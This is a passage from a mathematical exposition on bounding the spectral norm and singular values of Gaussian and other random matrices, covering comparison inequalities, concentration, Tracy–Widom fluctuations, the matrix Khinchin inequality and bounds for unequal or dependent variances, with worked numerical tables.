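The last step holds because the square of an average is at most the average of the square, and E‖g‖² = m. Vershynin and Herman (2007), in *Non-Asymptotic Theory of Random Matrices Lecture 10*, point out that the inequality is strict because the length of a Gaussian vector varies from draw to draw. The difference is tiny in high dimensions. For m = 1000, E‖g‖ ≈ 31.615 and √m ≈ 31.623.

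*Structured Random Matrices* (2016) credits this proof to Simone Chevet and Yehoram Gordon, and Vershynin credits Stanisław Szarek with noticing that comparison inequalities matter for random matrices. Gordon also extended the Sudakov–Fernique inequality from a maximum to a minimum of maxima, such as the smallest stretch factor of A, which is the minimum over v of the maximum over u of uᵀAv. Gordon's version requires the differences in the two families to have the right order when v changes and the opposite order when v stays the same. The formula above satisfies both conditions because the difference is zero when v = v′. This proves the lower bound of about √m − √n on the smallest stretch factor of a tall matrix.

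### Why the bound cannot be lowered

For large matrices, the average norm is √m + √n to leading order. The lower bound follows from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes how the singular values of a large random matrix spread out. If m and n grow in a fixed ratio, the squared singular values of A, divided by m, fill an interval whose upper end is (1 + √(n/m))². Any fixed interval just below this upper end contains a positive fraction of them, so the largest cannot stay a fixed distance below it. Multiplying the upper end by m and taking the square root gives √m + √n.

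For a large n × n matrix with independent standard Gaussian entries, the singular values divided by √n have approximately the density (1/π)√(4 − x²) between 0 and 2, whose graph is a quarter of an ellipse. When n = 1000, about 14 of the 1000 singular values are above 60, and the upper edge of the distribution is at 63.2.

A law about the proportions of singular values allows a few to lie beyond the edge. The comparison bound rules this out on average for Gaussian matrices, and limit theorems rule it out for many other distributions. *A Limit Theorem for the Norm of Random Matrices* (Geman, 1980) considers a p × n matrix V whose entries are independent draws from one distribution with mean 0 and variance σ², under a condition on how fast the higher moments grow. It shows that if p/n tends to y, then ‖VVᵀ‖/n tends to (1 + √y)²σ² with probability 1. Since ‖VVᵀ‖ = ‖V‖², ‖V‖ is close to σ(√p +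 √n) for large p and n.

Zhidong Bai and Yong-Quan Yin later needed only a finite fourth moment, E x⁴ < ∞ for an entry x, according to Vershynin's 2010 notes. This condition is also necessary, according to the notes by Vershynin and Yang, because ‖A‖/√n grows without limit if the fourth moment is infinite. The norm is at least the size of the largest entry, and an n × n matrix has n² entries. To keep them all below the order of √n, the chance that an entry exceeds √n must be smaller than about 1/n², which a finite fourth moment roughly ensures.

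The limit theorems do not give the distance between the norm of a matrix of a given size and its limit. For Gaussian matrices, the Tracy–Widom law describes the largest singular value in more detail. It gives an average norm of about 63.0 for a 1000 × 1000 matrix, so the comparison bound of 63.2 is about 0.4 per cent too high.

### Symmetric matrices

Many applications involve a symmetric matrix W. In the standard Gaussian model, the entries on and above the diagonal are independent, with variance 1 off the diagonal and variance 2 on it. If G is an n × n matrix of independent standard Gaussians, then (G + Gᵀ)/√2 has this distribution. The largest eigenvalue of W is the maximum of vᵀWv over a single unit vector v, so the comparison argument is even shorter than it is for G.

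Since vᵀWv = √2 · vᵀGv, two directions with inner product c have

E(vᵀWv − v′ᵀWv′)² = 4(1 − c²).

The process Y_v = 2g·v has expected squared difference 8(1 − c), which exceeds the previous one by 4(1 − c)². Since this gap is never negative, the expected largest eigenvalue is at most 2E‖g‖ ≤ 2√n. For n = 1000 the bound is 63.2, the same as for a general matrix, although a symmetric matrix has only about half as many independent entries.

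The spectral norm of W is the larger of its top eigenvalue and the negative of its bottom eigenvalue. Since W and −W have the same distribution, these two quantities have the same mean, which is at most 2√n. Both vary so little from draw to draw that the larger has the same mean to leading order. Vershynin sets the bound E‖W‖ ≤ 2√n as an exercise, and E‖W‖/√n tends to 2 as n grows.

The net argument also carries over, with one net instead of two. There are 9ⁿ points to check instead of 9²ⁿ pairs, but each vᵀWv has variance 2 instead of 1. These changes cancel, so the bound is again about 187.

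### Which proof to use

The table lists upper bounds on the average norm for three shapes of Gaussian matrix. It includes the matrix Khinchin inequality, which applies to a much wider class of Gaussian matrices but has an extra factor that grows with the logarithm of the dimension.

| Bound | Formula | 1 × 1,000 | 1,000 × 1,000 | 10,000 × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | √(mn) | 31.6 | 1,000 | 3,162 |
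| Net argument, spacing 1/4 | 2√(2(m + n) ln 9) | 133 | 187 | 440 |
| Matrix Khinchin inequality | √(2 max(m, n) ln(m + n)) | 118 | 123 | 431 |
| Comparison argument | √m + √n | 32.6 | 63.2 | 131.6 |
| Average norm (approximate) | | 31.6 | 63.0 | 131.4 |

The crudest bound on the spectral norm is the Frobenius norm, and the two are equal when the matrix has a single row. The bound loosens quickly as the matrix gains rows, because the Frobenius norm combines all the singular values, while the spectral norm is only the largest.

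The Khinchin bound is smaller than the net bound in all three columns, even though it has an extra logarithmic factor and the net bound is correct up to a constant. For square matrices, the net bound becomes smaller only when n exceeds about 20 million, so the Khinchin bound can be more useful at realistic sizes.

For an m × n Gaussian matrix whose entries all have standard deviation σ, the best bound to use is the comparison bound, σ(√m + √n). It has no unspecified constant, holds in every dimension, and is much tighter than every other bound in the table when both dimensions are large.

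The proof's weakness is that it depends on the normal distribution. The integration by parts that removes Xᵢ from E[Xᵢ f(Z)] holds only for normal variables. Bandeira and colleagues warn that the Sudakov–Fernique inequality fails in general for other distributions.

The net argument needs only a count of the points in the net and a bound on E e^(λX) for each response X = uᵀAv. Suppose each entry x of the matrix is a random sign, +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then the average of e^(λx) is (e^λ + e^(−λ))/2, which is at most e^(λ²/2). Multiplying over the independent entries gives E e^(λ uᵀAv) ≤ e^(λ²/2), the same bound as for a normal variable. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so a 1000 × 1000 matrix of random signs also has an average norm of at most 187.

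The same reasoning applies to every sub-Gaussian distribution, meaning one whose large values are no more probable, up to a scale factor K, than those of a normal variable. All bounded variables are sub-Gaussian. Vershynin proves that if the entries are independent and sub-Gaussian with mean 0, the average norm is at most CK(√m + √n), where C does not depend on m, n or the distribution. The theorem gives no value for C, but in particular cases, such as random signs, one can find a value by following the constants through the proof.

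The entries within a row can also depend on each other, under some conditions. The one-net version in Vershynin's 2010 notes requires only that the rows be independent of one another, and that each row have uncorrelated entries of variance 1 and a sub-Gaussian inner product with every fixed unit vector. For example, suppose the rows are independent, uniformly random points on the sphere of radius √n. The entries in each row are dependent because their squares must sum to n, but the bound √m + C√n still holds.

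Nets are also convenient when the adversary must choose from a complicated set. The argument needs only the number of points that cover the set at the given spacing, even if the set is curved, disconnected or has no simple formula. The comparison argument also extends to subsets of the sphere, but it requires the expected maximum of h·v over the subset, which may be hard to calculate.

For non-Gaussian entries, the bound proved at every size has a loose constant, and the sharp constant is proved only in the limit. For random signs, the Bai–Yin theorem gives a norm of about √m + √n for large matrices, while the net argument guarantees only a bound of 187 at n = 1000. Recent work narrows this gap by comparing other random matrices with Gaussian ones.

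*Comparison theorems for the extreme eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix* (2026) bounds the norm of a sum of independent, bounded random matrices using a Gaussian matrix with matching variances, and includes a matrix of random signs as an example. The result does not cover the smallest singular value. *Applied Random Matrix Theory* (2026) explains when such a substitution is accurate. The square of the largest possible norm of any one term must be far below the matrix variance, which for a matrix of independent entries with mean 0 is the largest total variance in any row or column. In a 1000 × 1000 matrix of random signs, each term is a single entry with norm 1 and the matrix variance is 1000, so the condition holds. It fails if a few entries account for most of the variance, and then the Gaussian value can be badly wrong.

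## From an average to a guarantee with a stated failure probability

The comparison bound limits the average of ‖A‖ over many draws, but an adversary attacks one particular draw. For a 1000 × 1000 Gaussian matrix, the average is at most 63.2. By Markov's inequality, a positive random variable exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. This gives only a weak guarantee, because a failure probability of 0.001 requires allowing a norm of 63,246. The norm varies by a fraction of 1 from draw to draw, because it depends only weakly on each of the million entries.

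### How far the norm moves when the entries move

For two matrices A and B of the same shape, ‖A‖ ≤ ‖B‖ + ‖A − B‖, and the same holds with A and B exchanged. The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, written ‖·‖_F, so

|‖A‖ − ‖B‖| ≤ ‖A − B‖ ≤ ‖A − B‖_F.

The Frobenius norm of an m × n matrix is the Euclidean length of the list of its mn entries. The spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm, so by the triangle inequality it is a function of the entries with Lipschitz constant 1. For example, adding 0.001 to every entry of a 1000 × 1000 matrix moves the list by a distance of 1, so the spectral norm changes by at most 1.

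Gaussian concentration applies to every function of this kind. If f has Lipschitz constant L and X is a standard Gaussian vector in any number of dimensions, then

P(f(X) ≥ E f(X) + t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2L²)) for every t ≥ 0.

The tail bound does not depend on the number of dimensions, so a function of a million normal variables obeys the same bound as a function of one if both have the same Lipschitz constant.

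The proof interpolates between two random vectors, as the proof of the Sudakov–Fernique inequality does. Let X′ be an independent copy of X, and let X_s = sX + √(1 − s²) X′, which is again a standard Gaussian vector. Integration by parts gives, for smooth f and g,

E[f(X)g(X)] − E f(X) · E g(X) = ∫₀¹ E[∇f(X) · ∇g(X_s)] ds,

where ∇f is the vector of partial derivatives of f, whose length is at most L. Choose g = e^(λf) with λ > 0. Then ∇g = λe^(λf)∇f, and the right side is at most λL² E e^(λf). Now let ψ(λ) = ln E e^(λ(f − Ef)). Dividing both sides by E e^(λf) turns the left side into the derivative ψ′(λ), so ψ′(λ) ≤ λL². Since ψ(0) = 0, it follows that ψ(λ) ≤ λ²L²/2. Markov's inequality for e^(λ(f − Ef)) then bounds the tail by exp(−λt + λ²L²/2), and λ = t/L² gives the result. The spectral norm has corners where its two largest singular values coincide, but smoothing removes them at no cost.

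With L = 1 and E‖A‖ ≤ √m + √n,

P(‖A‖ ≥ √m + √n + t) ≤ exp(−t²/2).

Many authors call this the Davidson–Szarek bound. The constant in its exponent is exactly 1/2, as in Vershynin's 2010 notes, so it can be used to compute numerical values, which is impossible with the textbook version because its constant is unspecified.

### Choosing t

Setting exp(−t²/2) equal to the failure probability δ gives t = √(2 ln(1/δ)). For δ = 0.001, t is 3.717, and the bound for a 1000 × 1000 matrix is 63.246 + 3.717 = 66.963. With probability at least 0.999, no perturbation of length ε changes the output by more than 66.963ε.

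The margin t does not depend on the size of the matrix, so t = 3.72 adds 6 per cent to √m + √n for a 1000 × 1000 matrix but 59 per cent for a 10 × 10 one. If the entries have standard deviation σ, the bound becomes σ(√m + √n + t). For a 1000 × 1000 matrix with σ = 0.01, this gives 0.67, whereas leaving t unscaled, an easy mistake, gives 4.35.

The bound holds for all perturbations at once, so trying many of them on one matrix does not raise the failure probability, but drawing more matrices does. If a system uses K matrices, the probability that the bound fails for at least one of them is at most K exp(−t²/2) by the union bound, so t = √(2 ln(K/δ)) keeps that probability at or below δ. For K = 100 and δ = 0.001, t is 4.80 and the bound is 68.04. The matrices need not be independent, and the adversary may see them all before choosing which one to attack.

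| Failure probability δ | Bound for one 1000 × 1000 matrix | Bound for 100 such matrices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 65.69 | 67.14 |
| 0.001 | 66.96 | 68.04 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 68.50 | 69.32 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 69.68 | 70.36 |

The same method works when K is not known in advance, for example when a system draws a new matrix every day. The k-th matrix then gets a failure probability of δ/(k(k + 1)), and these probabilities sum to δ over an infinite sequence. With δ = 0.001, the bound on the thousandth matrix's spectral norm is 69.68.

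The margin is larger for a symmetric Gaussian matrix W. Each off-diagonal variable fills two positions, so changing it by h changes the matrix by √2 h in Frobenius norm, and the largest eigenvalue has Lipschitz constant √2. Bandeira and colleagues combine this with the average bound 2√n to show that the largest eigenvalue exceeds 2√n + t with probability at most exp(−t²/4). A bound on ‖W‖ must also cover the smallest eigenvalue, which doubles the bound on the failure probability. For n = 1000 and δ = 0.001, the bound on ‖W‖ is 68.76.

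### The smallest singular value

Let A be a Gaussian matrix with N rows and d columns, N ≥ d, and let B be any matrix of the same size. For every unit vector v, the lengths ‖Av‖ and ‖Bv‖ differ by at most ‖A − B‖, so the smallest singular values of A and B differ by at most ‖A − B‖. The smallest singular value therefore also has Lipschitz constant 1, and it rarely falls more than a few units below its average.

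Concentration does not locate that average. The Sudakov–Fernique inequality cannot either, because the smallest singular value is a minimum over v of a maximum over u. Spreading a Gaussian family out along u raises the maxima, while spreading it out along v lowers the smallest of them, so knowing only that one family is more spread out than another does not determine which has the larger expected min-max.

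Gordon's inequality treats the two kinds of spread separately, and the families uᵀAv and g·u + h·v from the comparison argument meet its conditions. The minimum of maxima for g·u + h·v is therefore no larger on average. To compute that minimum, point u along g and v against h, which gives ‖g‖ − ‖h‖. Hence the average smallest singular value is at least E‖g‖ − E‖h‖. The two averages fall short of √N and √d by about 1/(4√N) and 1/(4√d), and the shortfall for d is at least as large, so the difference is at least √N − √d. Concentration then gives

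P(smallest singular value ≤ √N − √d − t) ≤ exp(−t²/2).

The probability that the bound on either the largest or the smallest singular value fails is at most 2 exp(−t²/2). With N = 10,000, d = 1,000 and a failure probability of δ = 0.001, t is 3.90. With probability at least 0.999, the matrix then stretches every direction by a factor between 64.5 and 135.5, so its condition number is at most about 2.1.

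The lower bound gives no information for a square matrix, since √N − √d is zero. For that case, Vershynin quotes the result that the smallest singular value is below ε(√n − √(n − 1)) with probability at most Cε + cⁿ, for constants C and c < 1. For n = 1000, the difference of square roots is about 0.016, thousands of times smaller than the norm.

### How much the norm really varies

The margin of 3.72 is far larger than the variation it protects against. Johnstone (2001), in *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis*, found the limiting distribution of ‖A‖² for rectangular Gaussian matrices. Define a centre μ and a scale τ by

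μ = (√(m − 1) + √n)²,

τ = (√(m − 1) + √n) · (1/√(m − 1) + 1/√n)^(1/3).

As m and n grow in a fixed ratio, (‖A‖² − μ)/τ approaches the Tracy–Widom law of order 1, which has mean −1.21 and standard deviation 1.27. For m = n = 1000:

- μ = (31.607 + 31.623)² ≈ 3998.0
- τ = 63.230 × (0.03164 + 0.03162)^(1/3) ≈ 25.19
- the mean of ‖A‖² is about 3998.0 − 1.21 × 25.19 ≈ 3967.5
- its standard deviation is about 1.27 × 25.19 ≈ 32.0

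The mean norm is about √3967.5 ≈ 62.99. A small change δ in ‖A‖² changes ‖A‖ by about δ/(2‖A‖), so the standard deviation of the norm is about 32.0/126 ≈ 0.25.

The bound of 66.96 is therefore about 16 standard deviations above the mean. According to Johnstone, the upper tail decays on the order of e^(−(2/3)s^(3/2)), where s is the distance above μ in units of τ. At 66.96, s is about 19, so the true failure probability is below 10⁻²⁰, rather than the stated 10⁻³.

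This slack raises the bound by only about 6 per cent, which hardly matters for limiting an adversary. It matters a great deal when using the norm to test for a hidden signal. Pure noise essentially never produces a norm of 65, but the test would not flag that value because it is below even the 5 per cent threshold in the table above.

The size of the variation follows from how closely the singular values are spaced near the upper edge, 2√n. The quarter-ellipse density puts about one singular value within a certain distance of the edge, and the largest singular value varies by about that distance. The distance is proportional to n^(−1/6), so it shrinks as the matrix grows, and it is 0.56 for n = 1000.

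The interpolation formula explains why the concentration bound misses this. With both f and g equal to the spectral norm, it becomes

variance of ‖A‖ = ∫₀¹ E[(u₁ · u₁(s)) (v₁ · v₁(s))] ds,

where u₁(s) and v₁(s) are the worst output and input directions after partly redrawing the matrix, with correlation s between old and new entries. If the worst directions stayed put, the variance would be 1. It is about 0.06, so the worst directions turn almost completely under a modest redraw. An adversary who has only a noisy copy of a Gaussian matrix may know the size of its worst stretch to within half a per cent and still have little idea which direction achieves it.

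### The same scale for uneven variances

Johnstone's result needs entries of equal variance. Brailovskaya and van Handel (2024), in *Extremal random matrices with independent entries and matrix superconcentration inequalities*, a paper published in the *Annals of Probability* in 2026, proved tail bounds of the Tracy–Widom size for independent Gaussian entries with any pattern of variances. Let σ₁ be the square root of the largest total variance in a column, σ₂ the same for rows, and σ* the largest standard deviation of an entry. If σ₁ ≤ σ₂ and the matrix has n rows, then

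P(‖X‖ > σ₁ + σ₂ + σ*^(4/3) σ₁^(−1/3) t) ≤ (nσ*²/(Cσ₁²)) exp(−Ct^(3/2))

for t up to σ₁^(1/3)σ₂/σ*^(4/3), with a universal constant C. With all variances equal to 1, the margin is t/n^(1/6), as the limit law predicts.

The proof shows that, for given σ₁, σ₂ and σ*, the moments are largest for a matrix made of separate blocks along the diagonal, each with equal variances. The norm of such a matrix is the largest of the blocks' norms, so the factor in front of the exponential comes from a union bound over the blocks, just as K came from a union bound over separate matrices.

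This theorem cannot yet replace the simpler bound in a calculation because C has no stated value. A version for Hermitian matrices, the complex counterpart of symmetric ones, has explicit constants. At δ = 0.001, it adds 5.0 to 2√n for n = 1000, compared with 3.9 from plain concentration. For n = 100,000, it adds only 2.3.

A second theorem in the paper covers matrices with no more rows than columns and has explicit constants when the entries are real. In that case, the norm exceeds σ₁ + σ₂ + σ*(1 + t) with probability at most 2n exp(−t²/2). This gives a bound of 69.6 for the 1000 × 1000 example, slightly worse than 66.96, but it holds for any variances.

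The finer margin helps only when σ₁ + σ₂ is close to the true norm, as when all rows have the same total variance and all columns do too. Suppose one row of a 1000 × 1000 matrix has entries of variance 5 and the rest have variance 1. The norm is then about 79, while σ₁ + σ₂ is about 102. The largest singular value is separated from the others, and Brailovskaya and van Handel note that its fluctuations are of order σ*, so the extra precision is lost.

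### Checking a bound by simulation

A simulation tests whether the matrices a program generates match those in the theorem. It generates a few hundred matrices with the program's own code, computes each norm with a full singular value routine, and compares the results with the theorem's prediction. Estimating the norm by repeatedly multiplying by A and its transpose takes less computation, but stopping early gives values that are too low.

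The mean and spread of the sampled norms test a program much better than a count of how often the norm exceeds 66.96. For 1000 × 1000 matrices, about 90 per cent of norms should fall between 62.6 and 63.4, and the mean of 200 draws should be within about 0.04 of 63.0. A correct program will in practice never produce a norm above 66.96, and zero such norms in 10,000 draws only shows, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure probability is below about 0.0003.

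The prediction is also good for small matrices. In Johnstone's simulations, with 10,000 draws for each size, 94.8 per cent of 5 × 5 matrices and 95.0 per cent of 100 × 100 matrices fell below the limit law's 95th percentile. The prediction is less accurate in the lower tail, where 0.3 per cent of 5 × 5 matrices fell below the 5th percentile.

When the norms come out wrong, randomly shuffling the entries within each matrix and recomputing the norm helps to find the cause, because shuffling destroys any dependence between particular entries without changing their sizes. The table gives approximate norms for several faults in a 1000 × 1000 matrix.

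| Fault | Norm | Norm after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 63 |
| Variance 2 instead of 1 | 89 | 89 |
| Mean 0.1 instead of 0 | 110 | 110 |
| Every column contains the same random baseline | 708 | 63 |
| Heavy tails (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to variance 1) | 97, varying widely | 97, varying widely |

A 1000 × 1000 matrix of independent standard Gaussian entries has norm about 63. A wrong variance multiplies every norm by the same factor, so dividing an observed norm by 63 gives that factor. A nonzero mean is harder to notice in the entries, but a mean of 0.1 raises the norm to about 110. The constant part alone has norm 100, and the noise adds about 10.

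In the fourth row, column i is (gᵢ − g₀)/√2, where the gᵢ are independent Gaussian vectors and g₀ is common to all columns. Every entry is exactly standard normal, so a histogram of the entries would look normal. But the shared g₀ term adds up over a thousand columns and makes the norm eleven times too large.

Measuring many quantities against one baseline makes their errors dependent. *Efficient learning of bosonic Gaussian unitaries* (Fanizza, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) describes two schemes for estimating an unknown operation on m modes of light, represented by a matrix with 2m columns. The first subtracts the same measured vacuum response from every column, which makes the columns of the error matrix dependent. The second measures each column with its own pair of opposite probes. It needs 4m probe settings instead of 2m + 1, but the error becomes a rescaled Gaussian matrix, so the sharp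 norm bounds apply.

When the entries have heavy tails, the norm varies widely from draw to draw and depends mainly on the largest entry. With the t distribution in the table, the largest of the million entries exceeds 80 on more than half of the draws, and the norm is at least as large as that entry. The discrepancy grows with the size of the matrix because the fourth moment is infinite.

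## Matrices with unequal or dependent entries

The bound √m + √n requires independent entries of equal variance. A noise source that is stronger in one row makes the variances unequal. The shared baseline that raised the norm of a 1000 × 1000 matrix from 63 to 708 made the entries dependent, although each was still standard normal. The bounds for such matrices start from the matrix variance, a single number computed from the variances and covariances of the entries. They differ mainly in whether they multiply it by a logarithm of the dimension.

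### Gaussian series and the matrix variance

Let X be an m × n matrix whose entries are jointly normal with mean 0, with any variances and any correlations. Any such list of entries is a linear function of independent standard normal variables g₁, …, g_K, so

X = g₁A₁ + … + g_K A_K

for some fixed matrices A₁, …, A_K. If the entries are independent, there is one term per entry, and each A_k has a single nonzero element, the standard deviation of that entry. If several entries share a noise source, the matrix A_k for that source has several nonzero elements.

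The matrix variance σ² is the larger of ‖E XXᵀ‖ and ‖E XᵀX‖, or equivalently the larger of

‖A₁A₁ᵀ + … + A_KA_Kᵀ‖ and ‖A₁ᵀA₁ + … + A_KᵀA_K‖.

In this section, σ² denotes the larger of ‖E XᵀX‖ and ‖E XXᵀ‖. For a fixed unit vector v, the mean squared stretch is E‖Xv‖² = vᵀ(E XᵀX)v, so ‖E XᵀX‖ is the largest mean squared stretch that an adversary can achieve knowing the distribution of X but not the draw. The term ‖E XXᵀ‖ is the same quantity for Xᵀ, which has the same norm as X. The root-mean-square norm of X is therefore at least σ.

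With independent entries, σ² is the largest total variance of any row or column. For a 1000 × 1000 Gaussian matrix, σ is 31.6, half the true norm. In the shared-baseline matrix, column i was (gᵢ − g₀)/√2, with the same random vector g₀ in every column. Along the direction v with all weights equal to 1/√1000, each output has variance (1 + 1000)/2 = 500.5. Summing these variances over the 1000 outputs gives σ = √500,500 ≈ 707, almost all of the observed norm of 708.

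### The matrix Khinchin inequality

The norm can exceed σ by at most a factor that grows like the square root of a logarithm:

E‖X‖ ≤ σ√(2 ln(m + n)).

Françoise Lust-Piquard and Gilles Pisier proved the inequality without this explicit constant, which comes from Joel Tropp's monograph *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015). The factor is 3.9 at m = n = 1000 and 5.4 at m = n = 1,000,000.

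Bandeira gives a proof that shows where the logarithm comes from. First replace X by the symmetric matrix of size d = m + n that has X in its upper right block, Xᵀ in its lower left block and zeros elsewhere. This matrix has the same norm and the same σ, so we may assume that X and all the A_k are symmetric. Write tr for the trace divided by d, which is the average of the eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue of X²ᵖ is ‖X‖²ᵖ, and it is at most the sum of all of them, so

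E‖X‖ ≤ (d · E tr X²ᵖ)^(1/2p) for every whole number p.

Expanding the power gives products of 2p matrices A_k, each multiplied by the average of a product of 2p normal variables. Wick's formula expresses that average as a count of pairings, that is, of ways to divide the 2p factors into pairs with equal indices. For p = 2 there are three pairings, which contribute

Σ tr(AᵢAᵢAⱼAⱼ) + Σ tr(AᵢAⱼAⱼAᵢ) + Σ tr(AᵢAⱼAᵢAⱼ),

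where each sum runs over all i and j. If the A_k commute, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter, the three sums are equal. A lemma of Artur Buchholz shows that this is the worst case. For any symmetric A_k, every pairing contributes at most tr (A₁² + … + A_K²)ᵖ, which is at most σ²ᵖ.

The number of pairings is 1 · 3 · 5 ⋯ (2p − 1), which is at most (2p)ᵖ. Hence E‖X‖ ≤ d^(1/2p) √(2p) σ, and taking p close to ln d gives √(2e ln d) σ. Using (2p)ᵖ instead of the exact count accounts for nearly all of the extra factor √e.

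Tropp's proof obtains the constant directly. It uses the trace of e^(θX) rather than the trace of a power of X. Because the rule eᴬ⁺ᴮ = eᴬeᴮ can fail for matrices, the proof relies on a theorem of Elliott Lieb about that trace. The last step is to minimise (ln d)/θ + θσ²/2 over θ, as in the bound on the maximum over a net, but with the dimension in place of the number of net points.

The monograph also gives a tail bound, P(‖X‖ ≥ t) ≤ (m + n) exp(−t²/(2σ²)), but it is often far too weak for large t. Gaussian concentration around the average is stronger because its exponent is −t²/(2σ*²), where σ* is the largest standard deviation of uᵀXv over fixed unit vectors u and v. For independent entries, σ* is the largest standard deviation of an entry, as in the previous section. A 1000 × 1000 standard Gaussian matrix has σ* = 1 and σ² = 1000, so the two exponents differ by a factor of a thousand.

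### When the logarithm is real

Let D be a diagonal matrix of size 1000 with independent standard normal entries on the diagonal. Every row and column has total variance 1, so σ = 1. The norm of D is the largest absolute value on the diagonal, which is about 3.4 to 3.5. The rougher estimate √(2 ln 1000) gives 3.7, and the Khinchin bound is 3.9. No bound of the form constant × σ can hold for all diagonal matrices, because the largest entry grows without limit as the matrix grows, while σ stays 1.

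For a dense Gaussian matrix of the same size, the norm is 2σ. The Khinchin bound of 123 is almost twice the actual norm, and its logarithmic factor is unnecessary here. This matrix differs from D in the third sum above, in which the pairs cross. Diagonal matrices commute, so for D the crossing sum is as large as the others. For a symmetric Gaussian matrix of size n, the first two sums are each (n + 1)² and the crossing sum is n + 3, which at n = 1000 is about a thousandth of either.

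The count in the proof would be much smaller without the crossing pairings. Of the 135,135 ways to pair 14 factors, only 429 have no crossing. In general, fewer than 4ᵖ pairings of 2p factors are non-crossing, and replacing (2p)ᵖ with 4ᵖ would change the factor √(2p) to 2.

Dependence between entries can make the logarithmic factor appear in the norm even when the matrix is dense. A Gaussian Toeplitz matrix has one normal variable for each diagonal, repeated along it. All its entries have variance 1 and σ² equals the dimension d, as for independent entries. But for large d, *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* puts the average norm between 0.83 and 1 times √(2d ln(2d)). At d = 1000 those limits would be 102 and 123, compared with 63 for independent entries. The matrices A_k here shift a vector by k places, and shifts nearly commute. Each shift changes little about a sine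 wave except its phase, so the adversary can choose whichever of roughly d frequencies the matrix amplifies most, much as it can choose among the coordinates for D.

### Independent entries with unequal variances

Let the entries be independent, with standard deviation bᵢⱼ in row i and column j. As before, σ₁² is the largest total variance in any column, σ₂² is the largest in any row, and σ* is the largest bᵢⱼ. The noncommutative Khinchin inequality bounds the expected spectral norm by max(σ₁, σ₂) times a logarithmic factor. Treating every entry as if it had the largest variance gives the bound σ*(√m + √n), which is sharp when the variances are equal but far too large for a large diagonal matrix.

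Bandeira and van Handel (2016), in *Sharp nonasymptotic bounds on the norm of random matrices with independent entries*, combined the advantages of both. For every ε between 0 and 1/2,

E‖X‖ ≤ (1 + ε) (σ₁ + σ₂ + 5σ* √(ln min(m, n)) / √(ln(1 + ε))).

The logarithm now multiplies only the largest standard deviation of any single entry. With equal variances the leading term is √m + √n, and for the diagonal matrix D the second term has the right order.

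The proof of the symmetric version compares X with a much smaller matrix of equal variances. After scaling X so that σ* = 1, the trace of X²ᵖ is a sum over closed walks of 2p steps among the row indices, and a walk contributes to the expected trace only if it uses each link an even number of times. Whenever a walk reaches a new index, the variances over all possible choices of that index add up to at most σ². The expected trace is therefore at most that of an equal-variance matrix with about σ² + p rows, apart from a factor for the number of starting points. The extra p rows are needed because a walk can visit up to p + 1 indices. The norm of the smaller matrix is about 2√(σ² + p), and taking p of order ln n is enough.

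A matrix with a million rows and columns, whose entries are standard normal within ten places of the diagonal and zero elsewhere, has at most 21 nonzero entries in each row, so σ₁ + σ₂ is 9.2. Treating all entries alike bounds the average spectral norm by 2000, and the Khinchin bound is 24.7. In the explicit bound of Brailovskaya and van Handel from the previous section, the tail adds σ*(1 + t) to σ₁ + σ₂. This limits the average spectral norm to about 15.7.

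A 1000 × 1000 standard Gaussian matrix with one row multiplied by 10 is a harder test for these bounds. The large row has total variance 100,000, so its length is about 316 and σ₂ = 316.2. Each column has total variance 999 + 100 = 1099, so σ₁ = 33.2. The largest standard deviation of any entry is σ* = 10.

| Bound on the average norm | Value |
|---|---|
| Length of the large row (a lower bound) | 316 |
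| Average norm (approximate) | 318 |
| Large row bounded separately | 322 |
| σ₁ + σ₂ with the explicit correction of Brailovskaya and van Handel | 401 |
| All entries given the largest variance | 632 |
| Bandeira and van Handel, with the best ε | 785 |
| Matrix Khinchin inequality | 1,233 |

The 2016 bound has the right form, but here it gives a worse value than the crudest method because its constant 5, which comes from generous rounding, multiplies σ* = 10. It is most useful for showing how the norm grows with the dimension. The best value in the table comes from treating the large row separately, which needs no new theorem. For any unit vector v, ‖Xv‖² is the square of the large row's entry in Xv plus the sum of the squares of the other 999 entries. The norm is therefore at most √(316² + 63²) ≈ 322. When a few rows or columns are known to be large, it is worth separating them out before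 applying any general bound.

For symmetric matrices, the 2016 bound is of the right order unless the variances are very uneven. It is too large for a diagonal matrix whose i-th diagonal entry has standard deviation 1/√(ln i), starting at i = 2. The norm stays bounded as the matrix grows, because the later entries shrink just fast enough to offset the growing number of entries, but the bound's σ*√(ln n) term increases without limit.

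Latała, van Handel and Youssef (2017), in *The dimension-free structure of nonhomogeneous random matrices*, removed this defect. Sort the rows of a symmetric matrix by their largest standard deviation, in decreasing order, and let bᵢ* be the largest one in the i-th row of the sorted list. Then, up to constant factors in both directions,

E‖X‖ ≈ σ + maxᵢ bᵢ* √(ln i).

For the diagonal matrix just described, the second term stays below 1 however large n is. A single very large entry lies in at most two rows of a symmetric matrix, so it adds at most √(ln 2) times its standard deviation. The right-hand side is of the same order as the average length of the longest row of X. A long row always makes the norm large, and for independent, centred Gaussian entries the norm is large only when some row is long, whatever the pattern of variances. The theorem gives no values for its constants, so it determines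 only the order of magnitude.

When the variances are unequal, the rule about long rows depends on the entries being normal. Yoav Seginer had proved that the rule holds for independent entries with any common centred distribution, provided that columns count as well as rows. He also showed that it can fail when the entries have unequal variances and lighter tails than the normal. One example is a matrix with a million rows and columns, made of 5 × 5 blocks of random signs along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Every row and column has length √5 ≈ 2.2. A block has norm 5 if its rows agree up to sign, which happens with probability 2⁹/2²⁵, or one in 65,536. There are 200,000 blocks, so with probability about 95 per cent at least one of them has norm 5. If the blocks were Gaussian, some rows would also be unusually long, and the rule would hold.

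### Dependent entries and intrinsic freeness

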